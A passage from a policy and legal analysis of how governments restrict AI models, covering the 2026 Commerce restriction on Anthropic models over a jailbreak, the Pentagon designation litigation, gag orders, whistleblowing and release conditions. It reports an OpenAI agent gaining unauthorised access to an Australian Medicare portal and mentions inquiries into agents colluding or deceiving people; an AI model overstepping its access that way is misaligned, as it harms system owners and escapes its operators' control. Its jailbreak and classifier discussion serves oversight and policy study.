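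This argument is persuasive for an agent that breaks into a server, since a break-in is not speech even when it is carried out by typing. It also works fairly well for model weights, but less well for a chatbot, whose main function is to produce text. People also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

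The argument fails for orders addressed to people. An engineer who explains a jailbreak is speaking, whether or not the model is a product, and so is a company that publishes a research paper about its model. Officials should therefore keep an order about the model separate from any order about what its operators may say, and justify each with its own evidence.

There is often a good reason to delay publishing the technical details of a jailbreak. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and most accept this delay without a court order. Agreeing on a publication date would protect users nearly as well as banning publication, and it would avoid most of the constitutional difficulty.

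### Gag orders

A government may also want to keep the restriction itself secret. Commerce sent the June order as a private letter, but Anthropic announced it. American law on national security letters shows what can happen when the recipient is barred from disclosing an order.

The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records from telephone and internet companies without asking a judge. It can add a gag order if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomacy. The company may still tell its lawyer and the staff whose help it needs to comply. If the company tells the government it wants the gag reviewed, officials have 30 days to ask a court to enforce it, and the court is supposed to rule quickly. The gag remains in force in the meantime.

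This procedure grew out of *Freedman*. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held the earlier law unconstitutional because it left it to recipients to sue. The court said the gags could be constitutional if the government had to go to court when a recipient objected, and Congress adopted this rule in 2015. But the standard of proof is much lower than in the Pentagon Papers case. A judge must uphold the gag if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms.

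Under the older law, a gag could last for years. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004. He could not identify himself as its recipient until 2010, and a judge lifted the last restrictions only in 2015. The FBI now has to reconsider a gag when the investigation closes or after three years.

A government that restricts an AI system should decide separately whether to keep the restriction secret and whether to keep its reasons secret. Customers notice at once when a public model goes offline, so hiding the order achieves little. A limit on which companies may buy a model is easier to hide and therefore easier to abuse. Some technical evidence may need to stay secret until engineers have fixed the fault. A gag order should specify which facts it covers and when it expires. It should also let the company talk to its lawyer and require the government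 to defend the gag in court if the company objects.

### What AI staff may report

An employee may learn that a restriction is not working or that the company has misled officials about it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

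Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to the person who reported one. Other staff in California can rely on an older law that protects reports of illegal conduct. That law is less useful for reporting a danger when no rule has been broken, as is common with a new technology.

US federal law mostly protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. A 2016 statute also gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Staff who handle classified information can report concerns to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but not to a newspaper. EU law is broader. It protects people who report breaches of the AI Act to their employer or a public authority, and sometimes lets them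 go public if the authority does nothing or the danger is imminent.

Contracts can discourage staff from reporting concerns even where the law protects them. In May 2024 OpenAI abandoned terms under which departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Any secrecy order or agreement should state plainly that it does not prevent lawful reports, because an engineer is unlikely to risk her own money to find out whether it does.

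Californian law would probably not have helped an OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn Australia about the Medicare portal in August, because the danger was far from catastrophic and the act does not list foreign governments as recipients. In such a case, the company itself has to give the warning.

### Telling the people affected

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September 2026. That was 29 days after the company recorded the incident and 84 days after the agent got in. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to July, but documents tabled in parliament place it in June.) ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

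A company should check its facts before reporting a break-in by its own system, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the confirmed details later. The agency could not repair the flaw until it heard about it, and in the meantime a criminal could have found the same way in. The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and Australian officials described the exposed information as not particularly sensitive.

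Australia lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tip-offs, and staff didn't open the message until a daily check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. KBIA reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two days later. Information Age reports that, in the meantime, government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

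On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six example cases but nothing on Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track". There is good reason to delay telling the public about such cases, because announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. That reason does not apply to the owner of the damaged system, who needs to know immediately and can be told privately without helping attackers.

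Existing laws may not require anyone to report an incident like this. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably excludes an agent reading health spending figures. Many data-breach laws apply only when someone gains access to personal information, which the portal did not hold.

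A legislature could fill this gap by requiring a developer to warn the owner of an affected system within, say, 72 hours of finding credible evidence of unauthorised access. The developer could publish its account once the owner has repaired the flaw, or at a fixed deadline if the flaw is still unrepaired. Any order that forbids a developer to discuss a dangerous model should expressly allow both the warning and the public account. Governments would have to provide a contact who answers at any hour.

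METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents as well. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents colluded or tried to deceive people. They would also look for the cause in the model's training and check whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts sooner.

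## Giving notice, reasons and an independent review

A company that loses the use of its model needs to know why before it can repair a fault or correct a mistake. In June 2026 Commerce told Anthropic which models it was restricting and how to apply for a licence, but not what was wrong with them. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk that spring, the company learned the factual basis only after it sued. American courts usually require more than this, even in national security cases, but export law makes it hard for a company to raise the issue in court.

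### What to tell the company, and when

Officials can give short reasons at once and fuller ones later. A schedule that satisfies the leading American cases might look like this.

| When | What the company should receive |
|---|---|
| With the order | The legal power, the models and uses it covers, the behaviour that worries officials, what to do now, and whom to call |
| Within 72 hours | The unclassified evidence, a summary of anything secret, and a chance to reply in writing |
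| Within about two weeks | A decision with written reasons by someone who took no part in the original order |
| Before the restriction becomes indefinite | A full hearing at which the company can challenge the evidence, and then access to a court |

Officials can do what the first row asks with almost no effort, because if they have decided to suspend a model, they already know what worries them. If they had confirmed in one sentence in June that Amazon's report described the problem, Anthropic's engineers would have known what to work on that night. Describing a jailbreak to the developer also adds little danger, since the developer already has the weights and can run the model without safeguards.

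Users need less detail, but they should be told which service has stopped and when to expect an update. They probably have no right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home could not demand one before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that loses access to a model is in much the same position. Whoever reviews the order should still ask such users for evidence, since officials may not know how much harm a shutdown does.

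### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

Procedural due process means the steps, such as notice, a hearing and an impartial decision, that the state owes before or soon after it takes away a protected interest. The Supreme Court explained how to work out which steps are necessary in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a state agency concluded, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that he had recovered. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The justices weighed three factors:

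1. how much the decision matters to the person affected;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
3. what the government needs, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The justices thought medical reports were fairly reliable, and he could reply in writing before the payments stopped. He would also receive back payments if he won at a later hearing. By contrast, a government that wrongly suspends a model does not normally pay the developer for lost sales.

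The test applies only if the government has taken away a protected interest. Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found one in the supply-chain case because the government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work. The June letter is a harder case. Commerce could cite an old rule that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could answer that it also lost its American customers, but Commerce would blame that on the company's inability to check nationality.

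Mark and Scher call the due process concerns about an AI licensing system negligible, but they still advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose product is already on sale has a stronger claim than one waiting for permission to release it.

### A 72-hour suspension and an indefinite one

The same three factors give different answers for a short suspension and an open-ended one.

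| Factor | 72-hour emergency suspension | Indefinite suspension |
|---|---|---|
| What the company loses | Three days of revenue and some goodwill | Perhaps the model's whole commercial life, since newer models soon replace it |
| Risk of a mistake, and value of more procedure | High, but there is little time to reduce it | High if nobody checks the first judgement; independent tests and a hearing can correct it |
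| What the government needs | To stop a possible attack before it happens | To keep a dangerous model offline, which it can do while a hearing takes place |

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a suspension costs the company and its users $20 million a day, and a three-day hearing would lower the chance of a mistaken suspension from 30 to 10 per cent. If the suspension lasts three days, the hearing saves an expected $12 million, which is 20 per cent of $60 million. But if officials hold the hearing before they act, the model stays online for three more days. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the danger is real, and attacks would do $100 million of damage a day, the expected cost of waiting is $210 million, so the government should act first.

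If the suspension will continue for another 100 days, the same hearing saves 20 per cent of $2 billion, or $400 million. The model is already offline, so nobody is exposed to attack during the hearing. The main remaining risk is that the reviewers wrongly release a dangerous model, which is a reason to choose competent ones.

The June letter applied "until further notice", so it was indefinite from the first day. Commerce could not have defended its lack of procedure by saying that the suspension turned out to be short.

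### Acting first and hearing later

American courts have long let the state act in an emergency before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy rotten poultry without first hearing from the owner, who could sue afterwards. In 1981 it allowed federal inspectors to stop work immediately in a dangerous mine, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

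A general reference to national security does not establish an emergency. Lin's order gives the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, which is urgent because the group could move the money if warned. A user could also save a model's dangerous answers during a notice period. But officials can tell the developer about the problem privately, so they would have to explain why even a few hours' discussion with it was too dangerous. In June, officials talked to Anthropic before the government's order, and Anthropic refused to take the models down. That gives the government a better argument for acting on 12 June than for leaving out the reasons.

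In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted a wait of about 90 days for a decision when the hearing comes after the suspension. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had suspended James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, without a hearing after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60 days. The Court considered how much the delay hurt him, why the government needed the time, and how likely it was that the suspension was a mistake.

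The indictment mattered to that last question because an independent body had already found probable cause to believe that Mallen had committed a crime. No comparable body had examined the case against Fable 5 before Lutnick sent his letter. Ninety days is also a much larger part of a leading model's commercial life than of a banker's career. Both differences suggest that a developer should get its hearing sooner.

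A hearing also comes too late if the penalty has already ended. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee a hearing and decision before the 15 days ended. For a three-day suspension of a model, a quick exchange by telephone and in writing may therefore be more useful than a formal hearing two months later.

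### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that reviews foreign purchases, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had been able to talk to officials and submit information, but nobody had shown it the evidence.

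In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated due process. Before taking the company's property, the government had to tell it about the planned decision, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could keep classified material secret. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges ruled that it did not bar a challenge to the procedure.

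The same court confirmed the rule in August 2026 in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". According to Lin's summary, the government must give notice, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written reply before it applies such a label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency.

This right would have let Anthropic submit its comparison with less capable models to the officials deciding the matter in June. But a company that wins a procedural challenge does not automatically get its product back. In *Hesai* and two earlier cases about terrorist designations, the court sent the decision back to the government and left the label in place in the meantime.

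### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Most of what judges have said about procedure for an American AI company comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The designation did not stop the public from using Claude, but it raised the same questions about notice and evidence as restricting access would.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services. Trump announced that the government was breaking with the company at 3:47 pm on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered defence contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

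The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The company claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process, exceeded its legal powers and acted without adequate evidence. Later that month Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. Her ruling, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, found that the lack of notice had probably violated due process. It also noted that the Pentagon had not considered less intrusive measures, although Congress required it to.

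Her final judgment of 27 August shows why notice matters. The whole case against the company was in a four-page memorandum, and the main concern in it was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. By the end of the case, the government had stopped defending this part of the memorandum. The company could have corrected the mistake in one meeting had anyone told it about the concern.

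Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, cancelled the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. She rejected only the claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, along with claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the other case, had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic, two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in this case was broader. It covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works, and the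 majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The courts' due process rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found no urgency and required advance notice, while the Washington majority found a legitimate need to act quickly and accepted a chance to respond afterwards.

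Lin's view is more convincing on the published facts. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could presumably have taken a week to hear the company. It also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the designation. The best answer for the majority is that even a slow removal has to start on some date, and that the Pentagon knows more than courts do about the risks of relying on a supplier it distrusts during a conflict.

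The courts also disagreed about the harm to Anthropic. The Washington judges pointed out that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to its growth after March because her injunction had been protecting the company.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion four days before the formal determination and found its reasons afterwards. In a proper decision, they wrote, officials identify a specific threat, consider its consequences and the alternatives, and record their reasoning before anyone acts.

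On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was known in early December 2026. The designation Lin had cancelled remained blocked and the other was still in force, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes.

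### How much court review export law leaves

Anthropic would have had fewer arguments against the June letter. Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary, ignore required procedure or exceed the agency's powers. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law, including its rules on court review. Several of Lin's findings against the Pentagon rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge could not have made those findings about an export order.

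Constitutional claims can still be brought. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe*, the case of the dismissed CIA employee, that Congress must speak very clearly to keep such claims out of court, and section 4821 does not mention them. Anthropic could therefore have claimed that Commerce denied it due process or restricted protected speech. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in the Pentagon litigation, argues that export controls on software are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

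A company can also claim that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, but this is very hard to prove. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel made this claim after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company in 2022, because a court that lacks the usual power of review can correct only an extreme error. Critics of the June letter have a good argument that answering a foreigner's question is not an export, but a judge could agree and still find that Commerce's mistake was not extreme enough to correct.

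A company affected by a BIS administrative action can also appeal within the agency to the under secretary, but the action stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. In 2026 the under secretary was Kessler, who had publicly defended the letter. A company could instead get a hearing by disobeying and contesting the penalty, but it would risk criminal charges.

Congress limited court review of export decisions because they often involve diplomacy and secret intelligence, and because a lawsuit could delay a control until the goods had left the country. These reasons are weaker when an order stops an American company's service, especially one it also sells to Americans. Congress could keep the exemption for ordinary exports but allow prompt court review when an order takes a whole AI service offline.

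### The European procedure

Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an older law on product safety. An authority must tell the company about a measure without delay, state the exact grounds for it, and explain how to challenge it and by what deadline. Before taking the measure, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond.

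Authorities can skip the advance hearing if the matter is too urgent. They must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The law does not define "promptly". The same authority carries out the review, so officials may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A company can also ask the EU's General Court to cancel a binding Commission decision, and to suspend it while the court considers the case.

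Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Commerce readmitted the first Mythos 5 users. If the Commission had believed that attacks were imminent, it probably would not have waited that long, and European law would not have required it to. The more important difference is that the Commission would still have had to give exact grounds, because under the European rules urgency can postpone the hearing but does not remove the duty to give reasons.

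### Dealing with secret evidence

Some evidence about a dangerous model comes from spies, intercepted messages or a company that gave it in confidence. A government can handle such evidence in three main ways, and each gives the restricted company less procedural protection than it would get in an ordinary case.

With an unclassified summary, officials can tell the company what the evidence shows without revealing its source. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court in California ruled on an Oregon charity that the Treasury had designated as linked to terrorism. The judges said that officials should have considered giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. But they upheld the designation because they thought neither step would have changed the result.

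A lawyer with security clearance can read the full evidence but cannot repeat it to the client. British special advocates, who represent a person's interests in closed hearings, normally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the secret material. The House of Lords ruled in 2009 that a terrorism suspect under strict restrictions must still be told enough about the allegations to answer them. Such disclosure is even more important in a technical case, because a lawyer who cannot consult an engineer may not notice that a test result is meaningless.

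In a closed hearing, the judge excludes the public and sometimes the company. If only the government is present, the judge hears from nobody with a reason to look for mistakes. The judge should then at least have an independent technical expert with a security clearance.

Officials can often separate technical evidence about an AI model from evidence about who has been using it. The developer usually needs the technical evidence to make a repair, and it can keep the details confidential. The evidence about users may have to stay secret. If officials suspected in June that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, as Albergotti reported, they could have told Anthropic to investigate certain accounts without saying why they suspected this.

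They could have shared even more. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, so the company had a way to receive classified information. Governments can also overstate the need for secrecy. In the supply-chain case, the Pentagon argued that its statute let it limit disclosure, but then filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

### Who can check the technical judgement

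A judge can decide whether officials followed the law, but usually cannot tell whether a jailbreak is serious. A technical reviewer needs the skill to repeat the tests, independence from both sides, and the power to change the result. No existing candidate for this role has all three.

| Reviewer | Independence | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Part of the Commerce Department; tests models under agreements with their developers | None of its own; officials may follow its advice |
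| Auditor hired by the developer | Separate from the government, but paid by the company | None, unless a law or contract gives its findings effect |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Separate employer, but depends on the company for access | Usually limited to persuading the company and informing the public |
| Court | Independent of both | Can cancel an order, but needs expert help |

CAISI has the best access to carry out the review, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which sent the letter. If CAISI supplied the evidence for the order, as Kessler's testimony, reported by S&P Global, suggests, it cannot provide an independent check on that order.

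The Atlantic Council article proposes that BIS restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. That would be an improvement, because Commerce could no longer act on a company's telephone call or an untested report. The article acknowledges that CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director. CAISI's staff would still answer to the same secretary as BIS, so the law would also have to protect them from pressure and let the company appeal to someone else.

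Outside auditors can be skilled, but one that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and making the developer pay. Embedded evaluators see how a company works and may notice a danger before officials do. But the company controls what they see and may limit what they publish, as OpenAI could with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who helped approve a model's safeguards should not decide whether those safeguards failed.

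American aviation law offers a better model. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days. If it finds no emergency, the suspension stops while the appeal continues.

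An AI review board could work similarly. It would need its own testers, secure access to the suspended model and members whom the commerce secretary could not dismiss over an unwelcome decision. It would make more mistakes at first because it would lack the aviation board's decades of accident investigations. It could still catch simple errors, such as blaming one model for an ability that every competing model also has.

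### Published criteria and the fear of delay

The Atlantic Council article also wants Commerce to publish the criteria for restricting a model already in use, and Congress to write them into law. At a minimum, they would define:

- the capabilities that trigger a review;
- the level of severity that separates a repairable fault from a national emergency;
- the notice a company gets before an order takes effect;
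- the way to appeal against an order or have it narrowed.

Technical details could stay classified, but a company would know what exposed it to a restriction. The executive branch would also have to send its written finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. Those committees could not lift the order, but an official who has to explain a decision to them that quickly is more likely to check the evidence first. The administration kept its August framework private despite the advice on publication.

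Critics can object that all this takes too long when a new jailbreak may spread in hours. Mark and Scher describe how slow ordinary rulemaking is. A White House review of an important proposed rule can take 90 days, public comments normally take 30 to 60 days, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If an agency needs to ask ten or more companies the same questions, getting permission can take up to 208 days.

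Agencies can shorten this process for good cause, such as an emergency. The D.C. Circuit let the government skip public comment on a 2003 rule that barred people the government considered security risks from holding pilots' licences. Auditors found in 2012 that agencies had issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. Export law is also largely exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure, although it requires public comment before officials place lasting controls on emerging technologies. Commerce could therefore publish criteria for its own letters quickly.

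Writing the criteria is slow, but officials would do it before an emergency. They would then decide faster during one because they would not have to argue about the standard. A hearing held after a suspension doesn't delay it.

Published thresholds have other drawbacks. A developer might design a model to score just below the limit, and a new kind of danger might not fit any of the listed capabilities. Officials should therefore be able to act outside the criteria for a few days if they explain in writing why the danger is new. Attackers could also learn which capabilities worry the government, but they would learn little from general descriptions, since developers already publish similar lists.

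The specialists who can explain the evidence to a reviewer are often the ones testing the developer's repair, so each day they spend preparing for a hearing could delay the model's return. A government that wants quick repairs and careful reviews will have to employ enough testers for both.

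## Ending a restriction: conditions, deadlines and restart

A hearing can settle whether officials were right to restrict a model, but the developer also needs to know what would end the restriction. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it set no conditions for lifting the restriction. Anthropic could apply for export licences, but nobody had written down which fault it had to correct or how to prove it had done so.

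### The parts of a release condition

A usable release condition specifies the fault, a test that would show the fault is gone, who judges the result, their deadline for deciding, and what happens if they miss it. The table compares the June order with a condition that Commerce could have written from Amazon's report.

| Part | The June order | A condition Commerce could have set |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A general risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Prompts like those in Amazon's report make Fable 5 write code that exploits a software flaw |
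| Test | None | Independent testers try 300 new variants of the prompts, and no more than three succeed |
| Judge | Commerce | A named team of testers, with an appeal to someone outside the department |
| Date | "Until further notice" | Seven days after Anthropic submits its repair |
| If nobody decides | The restriction continues | The restriction lapses unless a senior official renews it in writing |

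Officials should set the pass mark carefully. A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts would pass this test about two times in three, while one that blocks 97 per cent would pass about one time in 50. If officials allowed no successful attempts out of 300, the 99 per cent safeguard would fail 19 times out of 20, and the developer might spend weeks repairing something that already worked well enough. The test should also limit how many harmless requests the repaired model may refuse, because a developer could otherwise pass by blocking all work on code.

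Officials who can keep a model offline by doing nothing have little reason to hurry. If the restriction instead expires at a deadline, they have to decide, but the developer might withhold the model from testers until the deadline passes. The time limit should therefore start only when the testers have working access. A dangerous model could still return because the testers were busy with another one, so a senior official should be able to extend the deadline briefly if they give reasons.

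### Expiry, renewal and conditional release

A restriction with an expiry date ends on that date unless an official makes a new decision to renew it. Under a conditional release, the developer gets its model back in return for promises, and the government may restrict the model again if the developer breaks them.

In urgent cases, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Because the judge has heard only one party, the order should last no longer than it takes to hear both.

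The same reasoning suggests that the government should bear the burden of proof when it renews a restriction on an AI model. On the first day, it may have to act on a single report. Two weeks later, it has had time to test the model, and if it still cannot show that the fault remains, the original suspicion is weaker.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the records and the engineers. A government could fail to prove its case simply because the developer withheld the evidence. Dividing the burden avoids this by requiring the developer to hand over the repaired model and its own test results, after which the government would have to show that the fault remains. If the developer refused to hand these over, officials could renew the restriction for that reason alone.

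As with the first order, officials would have to prove only facts about the model, for example, that rephrased versions of a jailbreak still work. They would not have to prove that a disaster will happen.

### A timetable from drug trials

American drug regulation already has a procedure with most of these parts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can delay or stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold (21 CFR 312.42) if a drug exposes patients to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company running the trial has supplied too little information to assess the risk. In the second case, the company is much like a developer that "cannot rule out" a danger, but it knows it can get the hold lifted by supplying the missing information.

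Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem by talking to the company. It can then impose the hold by telephone, naming the studies it covers and briefly explaining why. It must send written reasons within 30 days. When the company submits a complete response to the problems the FDA identified, the agency has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain in writing why the hold will continue.

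Suppose a similar rule applied to AI, and an agency suspended a model on 1 March 2027 because certain prompts made it write working attacks on hospital record systems. The developer needs 12 days to train a new classifier once it has the written reasons. The agency then finds that rephrased prompts still work, and the developer needs another week to fix that. The table gives the dates if the agency uses all its allotted time, first under the FDA's deadlines and then with three days for written reasons and seven for each answer.

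| Step | FDA deadlines | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Agency suspends the model and names the fault by telephone | 1 March | 1 March |
| Agency gives written reasons | 31 March | 4 March |
| Developer submits its first repair | 12 April | 16 March |
| Agency refuses, because rephrased prompts still work | 12 May | 23 March |
| Developer submits its second repair | 19 May | 30 March |
| Agency lifts the suspension | 18 June | 6 April |
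| Total time offline | 109 days | 36 days |

The engineers work for 19 days in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the agency. The FDA's deadlines suit drug trials, which often last for years, but they are too slow for AI. OpenAI had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra only a month after Astra. Testers can run thousands of prompts in a day, while a drug's side effects may take months to appear.

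The drug rule also has gaps that an AI rule should not copy. If the FDA misses its 30-day deadline to answer, the trial still cannot restart without the agency's permission. The 30 days begin only when the sponsor submits a "complete" response, and the FDA can dispute whether a response is complete. If a trial stays on hold for a year, the agency may move the application to inactive status without deciding whether the drug is dangerous.

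Anthropic got Fable 5 back in 19 days without any timetable, well before the FDA's deadlines would have required even written reasons. That is some evidence for informal talks, but Anthropic could send senior engineers to Washington within two days and had the attention of several members of the cabinet. A small developer would probably have waited much longer to hear from officials, so a deadline would help it more.

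### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Commerce lifted the June restriction in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick restored access only for the Mythos 5 users named in an annex. Axios quotes his statement that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress" and reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a product reaches someone who should not have it.

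A list of known customers is a sensible response to that risk, because it limits who can pass the model on. But Lutnick did not explain what had changed since 12 June, when Anthropic already knew who its Mythos customers were. He also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", so an electricity company that built its defences around Mythos 5 could suddenly lose the model even if it had done nothing wrong.

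The letter of 30 June withdrew the controls on both models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three promises by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in the letter: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

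The conditions of this release were very loose. As Spencer Fane points out, the detailed terms are not public, and the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Almost any event could count as a change in circumstances. Anthropic's customers, who had lost the service, had no part in the agreement, and Spencer Fane advises them to demand contract terms that require prompt notice of any new restriction.

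Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" is striking because the president had disclaimed any compulsory licence for new models that same month, though social media posts are often loosely worded. In the same article, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

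### Which promises answered the danger

The new classifier was the only known condition that corrected the reported fault. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying has an even chance of success after 69 attempts if one in 100 gets through, but needs 693 attempts for the same chance if only one in 1,000 does. Anthropic did not publish the number of tests or how much the prompts varied, so outsiders cannot tell how well the classifier handles reworded prompts.

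The promise to report malicious activity fits the government's stated fear of foreign intelligence services, since a developer may notice suspicious accounts before officials do. Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. These promises cover a wider danger than the one Amazon's report described, which is reasonable because someone will find other jailbreaks.

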